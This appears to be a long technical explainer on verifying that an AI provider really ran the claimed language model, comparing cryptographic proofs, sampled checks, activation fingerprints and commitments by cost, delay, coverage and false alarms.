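# Verifying that a model computed a given output: the cost, latency and coverage of cryptographic proofs, sampling, locality-sensitive hashing and tensor commitments

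## What is checked, and how cost, delay and coverage are measured

Verifiable inference methods show that a particular AI model, given a particular prompt, produced a particular output. Inference means running a trained model. Most people who use large language models do not run the models themselves. They send a prompt to a company's servers, pay for the answer and get back text that contains no record of the computation behind it. Some verification methods produce a mathematical proof of the whole run. Others check a random part of it, or compare short summaries of the numbers the model computed along the way. In all of them, a prover runs the model and has to show that it ran as claimed, and a verifier checks the claim, usually with much less computing power.

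A provider might sell answers from an open model with 13 billion parameters (also called weights), the learned numbers that define the model. Anyone can download the weights, so it is clear which model the customer is paying for. The provider could still cut its costs or steer the answers in several ways.

- It could run a smaller model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of such swaps, gives the example of a provider that bills for Llama-3.1-405B and runs the 70-billion-parameter version.
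- It could store the weights at lower precision, with 8 bits per number instead of 16. For 13 billion weights that cuts the memory from 26 GB to 13 GB.
- It could put instructions of its own in front of the customer's prompt. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, tried a hidden prompt that told the model to recommend a vitamin supplement whenever a user asked about health.
- It could leave out some of the model's layers, the successive steps of its computation.
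- It could change the output tokens (the word pieces that make up the text) after the model has chosen them, or let a small model write the answer and run the large one over it afterwards.

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TensorCommitments* that faulty hardware or a wrong setting can have the same effects without any intent. A check that compares the computation with the claim catches both intentional and accidental deviations, or neither.

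A customer can use the returned text alone to check for model swaps, but only across many answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), an audit method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores answers by how improbable they are under the advertised model. In 13 of 16 test settings, at least 69% of simulated 200-request audits detected a provider that swapped the model on 10% of requests. In one of the other three settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform, and the audits almost never detected the swap. The result applies to the service as a whole and doesn't show whether a particular answer came from a substitute, so a customer who wants to check one answer needs more from the provider than text.

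### Why checking can be faster than answering

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, multiplies and adds them with its own weights, and outputs a new list, called activations, for the next layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer outputs 4,096 activations per token. The model uses these to compute a score for every possible next token. The serving software then either always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding) or picks one at random in proportion to the scores.

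A model knows all the tokens of the prompt at the start, so it can process them in one parallel pass, called the prefill. It has to write the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. This is called decoding. The 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 GB at 16 bits per weight, and the processor has to fetch all of it from memory to produce even one token, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such fetches when the provider serves one request at a time. Providers speed up decoding by processing many requests together and by keeping earlier results in a store called the KV cache. A provider can compress that cache to save memory, which Ong and colleagues include in their list of undisclosed changes.

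A checker who already has the finished answer can treat the prompt and answer as one long prompt. Each position depends only on earlier tokens, which are all known, so one prefill recomputes the activations that took hundreds of decoding steps to produce. Ong and colleagues give a validation time of 81 milliseconds for Llama-2-13B. Baser and colleagues measured 10.165 seconds for ordinary inference with the same model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The set-ups differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but validation is much faster. The checker still needs the weights and a GPU that can hold them.

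### Why two honest machines disagree

A checker generally cannot demand an exact match, because honest runs can give different numbers. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The 16-bit format BF16, which is common in model serving, has no value between 1 and 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, the total of 1.0043 is slightly past the midpoint and rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the sum rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds to 1 again. The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same result in both orders here, but order can change the result of other sums in FP32 too.

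A GPU computes each activation as a sum of thousands of products, which it splits among many small units. The split depends on the type of GPU, the routine the software selects, and the number of requests the server is handling together (the batch size). Batch size may matter most in practice. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), names varying load, and hence varying batch size, as the main reason nearly all services give inconsistent outputs.

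In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven FP32 matrix multiplications on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100, using identical inputs and NVIDIA's standard routines. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three GPUs. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99% of the output numbers differed, by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. Rounding noise is about ten thousand times larger at 16 bits.

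Errors of that size can change the text. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under greedy decoding in twelve settings (two GPU types, two GPU counts, three batch sizes). In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers diverge after such a flip. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve settings. A checker who runs the model on the provider's finished text avoids most of this problem, because both sides process the same tokens and only the small numerical differences remain.

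Fixing the order of addition can remove part of the disagreement. Software by Cooper and colleagues does this, and it produced identical bits on the three GPUs in all seven test cases. However, it covers only the linear layers, and a provider would have to adopt it and compute in FP32. Otherwise, the verifier has to accept differences up to some tolerance, or the two sides have to agree on a canonical model, an exactly specified version that uses whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

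### Commitments, openings and challenges

Most of the methods first require the provider to fix its numbers before it knows which ones will be checked. The full record of activations from one run, called the trace, is too large to send with every answer. Ong and colleagues calculate that for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens to Llama-3.1-70B, the last layer's activations alone take up 6.7 terabytes. The provider therefore sends a commitment, which is a short tag computed from the trace. Anyone who later sees a piece of the trace can check that it matches the tag, and the provider cannot find a different piece that also matches.

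The oldest construction in use here is the Merkle tree. It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, such as 32 bytes, so that nobody can find two inputs with the same result. Suppose the trace has four parts. The provider hashes each part, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two into one string, the root, which serves as the commitment. To reveal the third part later, the provider sends it along with the hash of the fourth and the joint hash of the first two. The verifier recomputes the root from these and accepts if it matches the commitment. This proof that the revealed part is the committed one is called an opening. Its size grows slowly with the size of the tree. For a trace of about a million parts, it takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Newer schemes replace the hashes with polynomials, which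 shortens the openings further.

A hash changes completely when one bit of its input changes. Small rounding differences between two GPUs would therefore produce unrelated roots even if both ran the model correctly, so a verifier can't check the computation by comparing the provider's root with its own. The verifier has to open individual values and compare those within a tolerance.

A commitment also does not show that the numbers are right. Suppose the provider skips layer 20, records that layer's input as its output, and commits to the whole trace. Every opening it is asked for will pass, because the false values are the ones it committed to. Baser and colleagues allow for this in their threat model, where a provider may "commit consistently to the incorrect transcript". *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), a paper on proofs for randomly chosen parts of a run, likewise separates sealing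 a trace from proving it correct. To catch the skipped layer, someone has to recompute layer 20 from its committed input and the published weights, then compare the result with the committed output. Requiring a proof of that one step would also catch it.

The verifier chooses at random which steps to check, and this choice is called the challenge. It must come after the commitment, because a provider that knew in advance that only layer 7 would be checked could compute layer 7 honestly and fake the rest. The provider must also be unable to predict the challenge or to try again with a different commitment. Many systems save a round of messages by deriving the challenge from a hash of the commitment, which makes retries possible. A dishonest provider can fabricate part of the trace, work out which steps the challenge selects, and alter the commitment slightly until the selection misses the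 fabricated part. Lim and Yong tried this on GPT-2, a small model, with two bad steps among 25 and three random checks. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, and the search succeeded after 1.35 attempts on average. They propose recording exactly one commitment per request with an outside party, and only then drawing the challenge from a source that the provider does not control.

### Costs and delays

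"The cost of verification" covers several quantities that different people bear at different times, and these can differ widely. In a run with Llama-2-70B, for example, Lim and Yong divided the computation into 163 chunks, committed to the boundaries of all 163 and proved five of the chunks.

| Cost | When it arises | Llama-2-70B run of Lim and Yong |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Once per model version | 19,459 s (about 5.4 hours) |
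| Prover time | Every checked request | 48,706 s to run the canonical model, 1,259 s to commit and prove |
| Verifier time | Every checked request | 46.3 s, without the model's weights |
| Memory | Registration and every run | About 387 GB at the peak of loading; the whole run took place on a 2 TB machine |
| Bytes sent | Every checked request | 4.34 MiB for the proof |

A busy service can absorb registration time most easily, because 5.4 hours spread over a thousand requests comes to about 19 seconds each. Prover time recurs with every request, and in this run nearly all of it went into executing the model in whole-number arithmetic. A paper that reported only the time "to prove" would leave out 97% of the provider's time on such a request. Memory requirements can rule out a method altogether. Baser and colleagues list 71 GB of GPU memory for a verifier that reruns Llama-2-13B, which is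 more than any ordinary workstation has.

Papers that cite the same figure also sometimes disagree about what it measures. For zkLLM, a 2024 system that proves every operation of a model, Ong and colleagues list 986 seconds as the overhead of committing per token and 803 seconds as the validation time for Llama-2-13B. Baser and colleagues list the 803 seconds as prover time and give 3.95 seconds for verification. Both cannot be right, and the second version is more plausible, since a proof that takes almost as long to check as to produce would be of little use. Ong and colleagues' estimate that an answer of 2,000 tokens would need 23 days of proving relies on the first version and counts the 986 seconds again for each token.

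Delay also has to be measured in two ways. Answer delay is the time that verification adds before the user sees the answer, and verdict delay is the time until the user knows whether the answer was correct. A provider can send the answer at once and prove it afterwards. Lim and Yong simulated such a service with twelve requests to a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Proving took 109 to 140 seconds for each of three batches, and verification took another two to three seconds. The proofs did not delay the answers, but the verdicts came about two minutes later. That is soon enough for a monthly audit of a supplier, but too late for a program that has already placed an order based on the answer.

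Answers can still be delayed even when the proof is produced afterwards. If the proof refers to a canonical model and the provider has to run that model to get the answer, the user waits for its slower arithmetic. In the 70-billion-parameter run, this took more than 13 hours for a context of eight tokens. Lighter schemes add very little delay. Baser and colleagues measured 98.6 milliseconds for the provider to commit and prepare its openings after a ten-second inference, so holding back each answer until then would make the service only about 1% slower.

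### Coverage

Checks are affordable largely because they leave things out. How much they leave out depends on three separate numbers. Request coverage, r, is the share of requests that anyone checks at all. Computation coverage, c, is the probability that a wrong step of a checked request lies in the part that the verifier examines. The detection rate, d, is the probability that the check flags a wrong step that it does examine. A wrong request is caught with probability

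r × c × d.

Suppose an auditor checks 10% of requests, examines 20% of the computation in each, and recognises 90% of the errors in the part it examines. The audit then catches 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.018, or 1.8%, of wrong answers. A report on it could still accurately quote the 90% figure.

A rate of 1.8% gives almost no protection against a single forged answer, but it is likely to catch a provider that cheats all the time. If the draws are independent, the chance of catching at least one of 165 wrong answers is 95%. Lim and Yong also consider deterrence, which requires that the audit rate, times the probability of detection in an audit, times the penalty, exceed the gain from cheating. At 1.8%, the penalty must be at least 56 times the gain, and someone must be able to collect it.

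The multiplication is valid only if each factor is conditional on the one before and the provider cannot tell when or where a check will fall. A provider that recognises an auditor's requests and serves only those honestly reduces r to zero for all other requests, regardless of the audit plan. The middle factor, c, also depends on how the error is spread. Baser and colleagues split it into the probability that the verifier selects the bad layer and the probability that it then samples a wrong number within that layer. Deviations smaller than the tolerance do not count as wrong. If the verifier selects the layer with probability 20% and samples ten of its numbers, c is 20% when all the numbers are wrong. When only 1% are wrong, the ten samples include a wrong number about 9.6% of the time, and c falls below 2%.

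The detection rate d depends on both the check and the attack, so a figure for d means little without knowing which attacks were tested. Ong and colleagues, whose method compares fingerprints (short summaries of the last layer's activations), report no misses in their own tests with other models, altered prompts and lower precision. Baser and colleagues report a detection rate of 82.59% for the same method against attacks they designed to leave the last layer nearly unchanged. Their figure calls for some caution because they were promoting a rival scheme, but a dishonest provider would also choose attacks that the check is likely to miss.

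The three factors also show where each family of methods saves work. A complete proof brings c to 100% and d very close to 100% for the canonical model, but it may take so much computation that r has to fall. Random checks inside a run lower c. With fingerprints, the verifier reruns the entire model but compares only a small extract of the result, so the uncertainty is in d.

### False alarms

A verifier can raise the detection rate d by tightening its tolerance, but it then starts to reject honest runs that rounded differently. The share of honest runs it rejects is the false alarm rate, and a detection rate is hard to interpret without it. *API-TAIL* shows how closely the two rates can be linked. Honest providers use different sampling settings and default prompts, so *API-TAIL* sets the alarm threshold high enough to let a range of legitimate configurations pass. On 26 honest services,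 the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% per audit. Two earlier text-based tests, calibrated on the same range and tried on short answers, also raised almost no false alarms, but they caught none of the simulated providers that swapped 10% of their answers.

When cheating is rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most accusations false. Suppose 1% of 10,000 checked requests are wrong, c and d are as in the example above, and the false alarm rate is 1%. The auditor catches 18 of the 100 wrong requests and flags 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about 85% of its accusations are false. Checking more layers per request raises the false alarm rate unless the tolerance is also loosened. If each layer checked has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a request with 20 layers checked has about a 2% chance.

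Customers may have reasons to cause false alarms, for instance when a failed check brings a refund. Ong and colleagues say a customer could search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors early in the computation, so that an honest provider fails the check. They leave defending against this to future work.

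## Complete cryptographic proofs of a model run

A complete proof needs no tolerance for rounding differences, so it avoids the false alarms they cause. The prover and verifier agree on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which gives each combination of prompt and random seed exactly one correct output. The prover shows that it followed every step of that model. The verifier doesn't rerun the model or need its weights. It checks equations at a few random points, which is enough because a wrong result breaks the equations at almost every point.

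### Checking a product without repeating it

Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, and Freivalds' check verifies a matrix product faster than recomputing it. Suppose a prover claims that the product of A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (2, 3), and computes Br = (28, 38) and then A(Br) = (104, 236). It then computes Cr, which is also (104, 236), so it accepts. If the prover had written 23 in place of 22, the first entry of Cr would be 107 and the verifier would reject.

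The check saves no work on matrices this small. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million, because it only multiplies matrices by vectors. However, the check has a small chance of accepting a wrong product. A wrong row of C passes only if its errors, weighted by the entries of r, add up to zero. For any wrong number in the row, once the other entries of r are fixed, at most one value of the matching entry makes the sum zero. If the verifier draws each entry at random from two billion values, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most one in two billion.

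The verifier must draw r only after the prover has committed to C. A prover that knew r would be (2, 3) could raise 19 by 3 and lower 22 by 2, and the first row would still give 104. Freivalds' check also requires the verifier to hold all three matrices, which for a language model means the weights and every activation. The rest of the pipeline removes that requirement.

### The model in whole numbers

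*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a complete proof system for models such as Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32.5 billion parameters. The system converts every weight to a whole number between −127 and 127 and keeps a separate scale for each column. Before each matrix product, the model divides each row of activations by the smallest power of two that brings all entries into that range, then rounds. For example, the row (300, −1000, 45) needs a divisor of 8 and becomes (38, −125, 6). A sum of up to 32,768 products of such numbers stays below 2^29 and is exact, so the order of addition does not affect the result.

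The original floating-point arithmetic could in principle be proved, but *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) reports that this increases proving time by a factor of more than 1,200. Using whole numbers instead means that the proof covers a slightly different model. In Solberg's case, that model picks the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a test text.

The canonical model also has to fix the random choices. In Sable, the customer sends a random number with the prompt, and a hash of that number, the prompt and the model's commitment becomes the seed for sampling, so the provider can't draw several answers and keep the one it likes best. It could still refuse requests until a customer's number produces an answer it likes, so customers would have to count refusals. The statement to be proved also includes the rule for when an answer ends, or a provider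 could cut any answer short and still prove it.

### From operations to equations

The proof uses arithmetic in a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Results that reach p wrap round, like hours on a clock. Division also works, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, a property that most of what follows relies on.

Additions and multiplications carry over directly. Rounding needs some help from the prover. To divide 1,003 by 16 and round, it supplies the result 63 and a remainder of 3, and the equation is

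1,003 + 8 = 16 × 63 + 3.

The 8 is half of 16 and turns rounding down into rounding to the nearest whole number. The equation alone would also hold for 62 with a remainder of 19, so the proof must show that the remainder is between 0 and 15.

The choice of p affects both speed and safety. zkLLM, the 2024 system that first proved models of up to 13 billion parameters, uses a prime of about 255 bits. Every intermediate result fits, but each multiplication takes many machine instructions. Sable uses p = 2,130,706,433, which fits into a 32-bit machine word. With a prime this small, an equation can hold in the field but be false for ordinary whole numbers. If p were 17, 3 × 12 = 2 would hold, because 36 is two more than 2 × 17. Solberg rules this out by bounding the terms of every equation below p. In a test on a small model, one forgery that exploited such a false equation changed every generated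 token. The verifier rejects it, but would have accepted it if one of the equations had been written in a more obvious form.

### Sumcheck

The sumcheck protocol does roughly what Freivalds' check does, for a verifier that doesn't have the matrices. It starts by turning each matrix into a formula. If we number the rows and columns of the 2 × 2 matrices above 0 and 1, the formula A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k gives the entry of A in row x and column k, so A(1, 0) = 3. Similarly, B(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y and C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy. The formulas also have values at points outside the matrices, such as x = 2 and y = 3. One wrong entry in C changes the formula's value at almost all of these points.

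The verifier picks x = 2 and y = 3, and the prover claims that C(2, 3) = 100. If C is the true product of A and B, 100 must equal the sum of A(2, k) × B(k, 3) over k = 0 and k = 1.

1. The prover sends the polynomial g(k) = A(2, k) × B(k, 3) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. It picks a random k, say 7, and computes g(7) = 264.
4. It obtains A(2, 7) = 12 and B(7, 3) = 22, and accepts because 12 × 22 = 264.

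Now suppose C contains 23 instead of 22. Then C(2, 3) is 97, and the prover needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 97. It might send 40 + 15k + 2k², which passes the second step. But at k = 7 this gives 243, so the last step fails. Any false polynomial of degree 2 agrees with the true one at no more than two points, so a random k from a large field almost always reveals the error.

For a matrix with 4,096 columns, k has 12 binary digits, and the protocol takes 12 rounds, one per digit. However large the matrices are, the verifier needs only one value of A's formula and one of B's. The value of A's formula is a claim about activations from an earlier step, so the proof starts at the answer and works backwards to the prompt. Once the prover has run the model, its extra work for a product grows with the number of entries in the matrices, which is far smaller than the number of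 multiplications.

### Lookup tables for softmax and other nonlinear steps

Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to one, needs exponentials, but sumcheck handles only additions and multiplications. The canonical model therefore includes a public table with the rounded exponential of every permitted input, and the prover shows that each input-output pair it used is in the table. The range checks on remainders use the same technique, with a table of the permitted values.

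Solberg uses a method called LogUp for this. Suppose the table contains 2, 3 and 5, and the prover looked up 2, 2 and 5. For every Z,

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 2) + 0/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5).

The left side has one fraction per lookup. The right side has one per table entry, and each numerator is a count supplied by the prover. If the prover had used the value 4, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 4), and no counts could make the two sides equal. The verifier tests the equation at a random Z, using further rounds of sumcheck to avoid adding up the fractions itself. When the table holds pairs, the protocol first uses a random multiplier to combine each pair into a single number.

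This method fails if there are too many lookups. In a field of characteristic p, p copies of the same false fraction add up to zero, so a prover could make the same false lookup p times without being caught. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion lookups, roughly fifty times p, so Solberg splits them into 103 batches of fewer than p lookups each.

Table size is another limit, because each extra bit of input doubles the number of rows. A common remedy, described in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), is to cut a long input into pieces of 5 to 12 bits and look up each piece. This works well for exponentials, since the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. zkLLM has its own lookup method and a dedicated protocol for attention.

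The 108 billion lookups come to about 26 million per token, while the model performs around 32 billion multiplications per token with its weights, or about 1,200 for every lookup. Even so, Solberg attributes almost all of the prover's work to lookups, commitments and constraint checking. This may partly explain why Yoon and colleagues found that using fewer bits per number doesn't cut proving time in proportion.

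### Binding the weights and activations

Each sumcheck ends with a claim such as A(2, 7) = 12. The verifier has no copy of A, so the prover must have committed to it beforehand and must now open its formula at a point that isn't an entry of the matrix. This requires a polynomial commitment, because an ordinary Merkle tree can open only the entries themselves.

In Sable, the prover treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at twice as many points as there are coefficients, and puts the results in a Merkle tree. To open a value, the prover repeatedly folds the list to half its length using random challenges until one number is left, and the verifier checks the folding at 153 random places. This spot check is effective because two different lists give results that differ at more than half of the points. In a raw trace, a false number might sit in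 one place among billions, and the same check would probably miss it.

The prover commits to the weights once per model version and to the activations for each request. For an open model, anyone can recompute the weight commitment from the published files. The verifier must compute the weight commitment and the contents of the lookup tables itself or get them from a public registry. A provider that supplied its own tables could replace softmax with a different function and still produce a valid proof.

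### Why a false proof almost never passes

The soundness error is the probability that a false claim passes. In a 12-round sumcheck with polynomials of degree 2, it is at most 24 divided by the number of possible challenges. If the challenges are drawn from Sable's basic field, that is about one in 89 million, which would be too high because the prover derives the challenges from hashes of its own messages and can retry without the verifier seeing the failed attempts. Solberg therefore draws them from a larger field with about 2^124 elements, which reduces the error for this step to about 10^−36.

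Solberg derives an error of 2^−103 per attempt for the whole proof, or about one in 10^31. Part of this margin comes from a puzzle of roughly a billion hash computations that the prover must solve before it learns which places the verifier will check. A dishonest prover that made 10^18 attempts would have only about one chance in ten trillion. Retrying worked so well in Lim and Yong's attack because the check they attacked covered only three of 25 steps.

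These figures apply to the protocol as specified, under standard assumptions about hash functions. They don't cover mistakes in the verifier's code or a forgotten bound like the one described above. Solberg's tests corrupt each message of a proof in turn and confirm that the verifier rejects the result. For FlashProve, a system that Anthropic released in 2026, the developers also proved the protocol sound in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They checked the programs themselves with ordinary tests.

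### What zero knowledge adds

A sound proof can still reveal secrets. Each Sable proof opens every column of weights at 153 random places. Solberg calculates that after about 19,000 proofs a customer could work out all the weights. At the measured speed, one GPU would produce that many in about 20 days, so a company with a secret model could not use the system as it stands. The verifier also needs the full token sequence, including any instructions the provider added before the prompt. If several customers' requests share one proof, each customer sees values from the others' activations.

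A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The prover mixes random numbers into the committed data and its messages, so that the values it opens look random. FlashProve and zkLLM do this to hide the weights. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out a leak that this masking doesn't stop. If an honest provider sometimes can't produce a proof because its floating-point server and the whole-number model give different results, each failure depends on hidden activations and so reveals something about them.

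Zero knowledge may not add much overhead. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* gives a figure of about 3% for VEIL, a tool from the company Succinct for adding zero knowledge to proof systems of Sable's general type. The figure is Succinct's own, and the cryptographic arguments behind VEIL had not yet been peer reviewed. Solberg expects that combining the known techniques with a prover as large as Sable's will need its own security analysis.

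### Measured proving times

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead of general-purpose proofs at a factor of 1,000 or more and concludes that complete proofs of large models still appear infeasible. The newest systems have a much lower overhead. The table converts the proving times that Solberg lists to seconds per token. The next column divides these times by the number of parameters and is in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). For the two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters are counted.

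| System and model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Seconds per token | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 0.39 | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (16.2 of 400.7 billion active) | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.009 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.023 | 0.69 | No |
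| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 253 s | 0.015 | 0.48 | No |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 0.024 | 0.75 | No |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B (3.3 of 30.5 billion active) | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 0.021 | 6.27 | No |

Solberg lists zkLLM's 803 seconds as proving time and its 986 seconds as a one-time commitment, which supports the second of the two conflicting readings above. The 4,096-token proof for Qwen2.5-32B took a minute and a half, compared with about 67 minutes at zkLLM's rate per parameter.

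Proving four sequences together takes less time per token than proving one, because they share the work on the weights. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens takes longer per token, because attention compares each token with all earlier ones. The mixture-of-experts model uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen2.5-32B, but proving it is only 8% faster. The prover still has to handle the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights, and the work for attention doesn't shrink when fewer experts are active.

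FlashProve has the lowest time per token in the table, but its proofs establish less about the answer. By default, each proof covers the computation over a window of 1,024 tokens and confirms only the next token. The batch of 24 windows therefore took 9.3 seconds per confirmed token. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly than the default mode checks its one token. Neither mode covers random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes as complete. Sable's proofs cover every generated token, the sampling and the stopping rule.

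*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) also proves all generated tokens. According to the paper, zkLLM dealt only with components such as softmax, and zkGPT, a 2025 system for GPT-2, covered a single token. DeepProve proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 (0.34 seconds per token) and 86 for Gemma 3 (0.70 seconds per token). Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. The speed for GPT-2 is close to zkLLM's for Llama-2-13B, although the smallest GPT-2 has about a hundredth of the parameters. The paper still claims to be 20 to 60 times faster than the state of the art, which would fit the published GPT-2 timings of 15.8 seconds for zkLLM and 21.8 seconds for zkGPT if each timing covered one token. In that case, much of the speedup may come from proving many tokens together, and that part would not carry over to a system that already does so.

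*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs from reusable parts, one for each type of operation, so that a new model architecture doesn't need a new proof system. It claims smaller proofs that take less computation to verify, with efficiency "competitive" with the best interactive protocols. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a complete run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and verified the proof in 0.28 seconds. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable announced in August 2026 that it had made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The company labels its measurements, taken on a single H100, as alpha results.

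### Where the speed-up comes from

Per parameter and token, Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B take 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM's, partly because of faster hardware. Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's A100. If proving time fell in proportion to the number of cores, adjusting for this would leave a factor of 11 to 18. Sable's GPU also has a higher clock speed, but even if that doubled the hardware advantage, better protocols and programming would still account for a factor of roughly 6 to 9. This calculation probably overestimates the effect of hardware, because some of the largest steps in Sable's prover already use 83 to 88% of the memory bandwidth and wouldn't run faster with more cores.

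Dropping zero knowledge is unlikely to explain much of the remainder, since FlashProve keeps it and is still 54 times faster than zkLLM per active parameter and token on an H100. FlashProve's short windows help, because attention is a small part of the work at 1,024 tokens. The smaller prime and hash-based commitments probably matter more, but these commitments produce longer proofs than zkLLM's, which rely on slower mathematics. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, and a FlashProve proof is about 18.8 MB. Solberg plans to shrink the proof by proving that a verifier would accept it, but has built only the first component of this extra layer.

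The cost per parameter and token fell about fiftyfold between zkLLM in April 2024 and the two systems of late 2026. If the decline was steady, the cost halved every five to six months. This estimate uses only two dates and includes the change in hardware, so it is a weak basis for forecasts.

### Whether proofs can keep pace with serving

Proving a Qwen2.5-32B run with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own server for the integer version of the model, and about 90 times as long as with an ordinary 8-bit server. Song cites a similar range for FlashProve, 71 to 93 times the prefill time per GPU. At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens.

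Proving can already keep up with generation when a single user has a GPU to themselves. Solberg's server takes about 37 milliseconds to generate each token, so a 4,000-token answer to a short prompt takes two and a half minutes. A second GPU can prove that answer in about a minute and a half, because the prover processes the finished text in one pass.

Keeping up with a commercial service is much harder because it handles many requests together. With 32 requests at once, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token answer, Solberg's server finishes in about 77 seconds. Proving those 147,000 tokens at Sable's measured rates would take one GPU between 38 and 56 minutes. Each serving GPU would need 30 to 43 proving GPUs, or 50 to 75 if it ran the faster 8-bit version. The lower number in each range assumes that four sequences share a proof. Without zero knowledge, sharing is acceptable only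 if the sequences belong to the same customer or an auditor does the checking.

The canonical model no longer delays the answer by much. For a single 4,096-token prompt, its first token arrives after 1.24 seconds, compared with 0.46 seconds from the 8-bit server. The verdict on a request of that length takes nearly two minutes, with 92.5 seconds for proving and 18.8 seconds for verification on one processor core. Adding GPUs lets a service prove more requests, but it shortens the wait for each verdict only if the GPUs can share one proof. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so a different machine can work on each layer at the same time. However, its verification time of 22 milliseconds for 12 layers applies to circuits with only 16,384 rows each, while one layer in Sable's 4,096-token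 proof involves about 1.3 billion committed numbers.

Memory also limits the length of requests that can be proved. In Solberg's trials, a single sequence of 32,000 tokens no longer fitted on the 96 GB GPU, so longer requests would need a different prover or more hardware. For requests that fit in memory, a provider running one proving GPU for each serving GPU could prove 1 to 3% of its traffic. To cover more requests with the same hardware, it would have to prove only part of each run, as Lim and Yong do.

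## How rounding differences limit what a check can establish

A complete cryptographic proof can show with certainty that a provider ran a whole-number model, but that model differs slightly from the floating-point one the customer asked for. A verifier that checks the floating-point model has to accept small rounding differences, and a provider can hide small changes among them. Changing the serving software can make honest floating-point runs give identical results, but it also makes them slower.

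### How closely a canonical model matches the original

A canonical model can fail completely if it rounds in the wrong place, as Lim and Yong found with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model adds its result to a running list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. Lim and Yong's first canonical version stored these numbers with 12 bits, which allows 4,096 different values, and it wrote nonsense. If the largest entries are around -1,000 and 1,000, neighbouring values are about 0.5 apart, and many of the smaller entries round to zero. In a test with 16 short prompts, the original and canonical versions read the same eight-token continuations but chose the same next token at only 16% of positions.

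The repair kept the residual stream at about 24 bits and rounded it to 12 only immediately before operations that require narrower inputs. Agreement rose to about 90%. Lim and Yong also tried cutting off the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end, which gives finer steps for the rest. Agreement then fell to 3%, so the model's output seems to depend on the rare large values.

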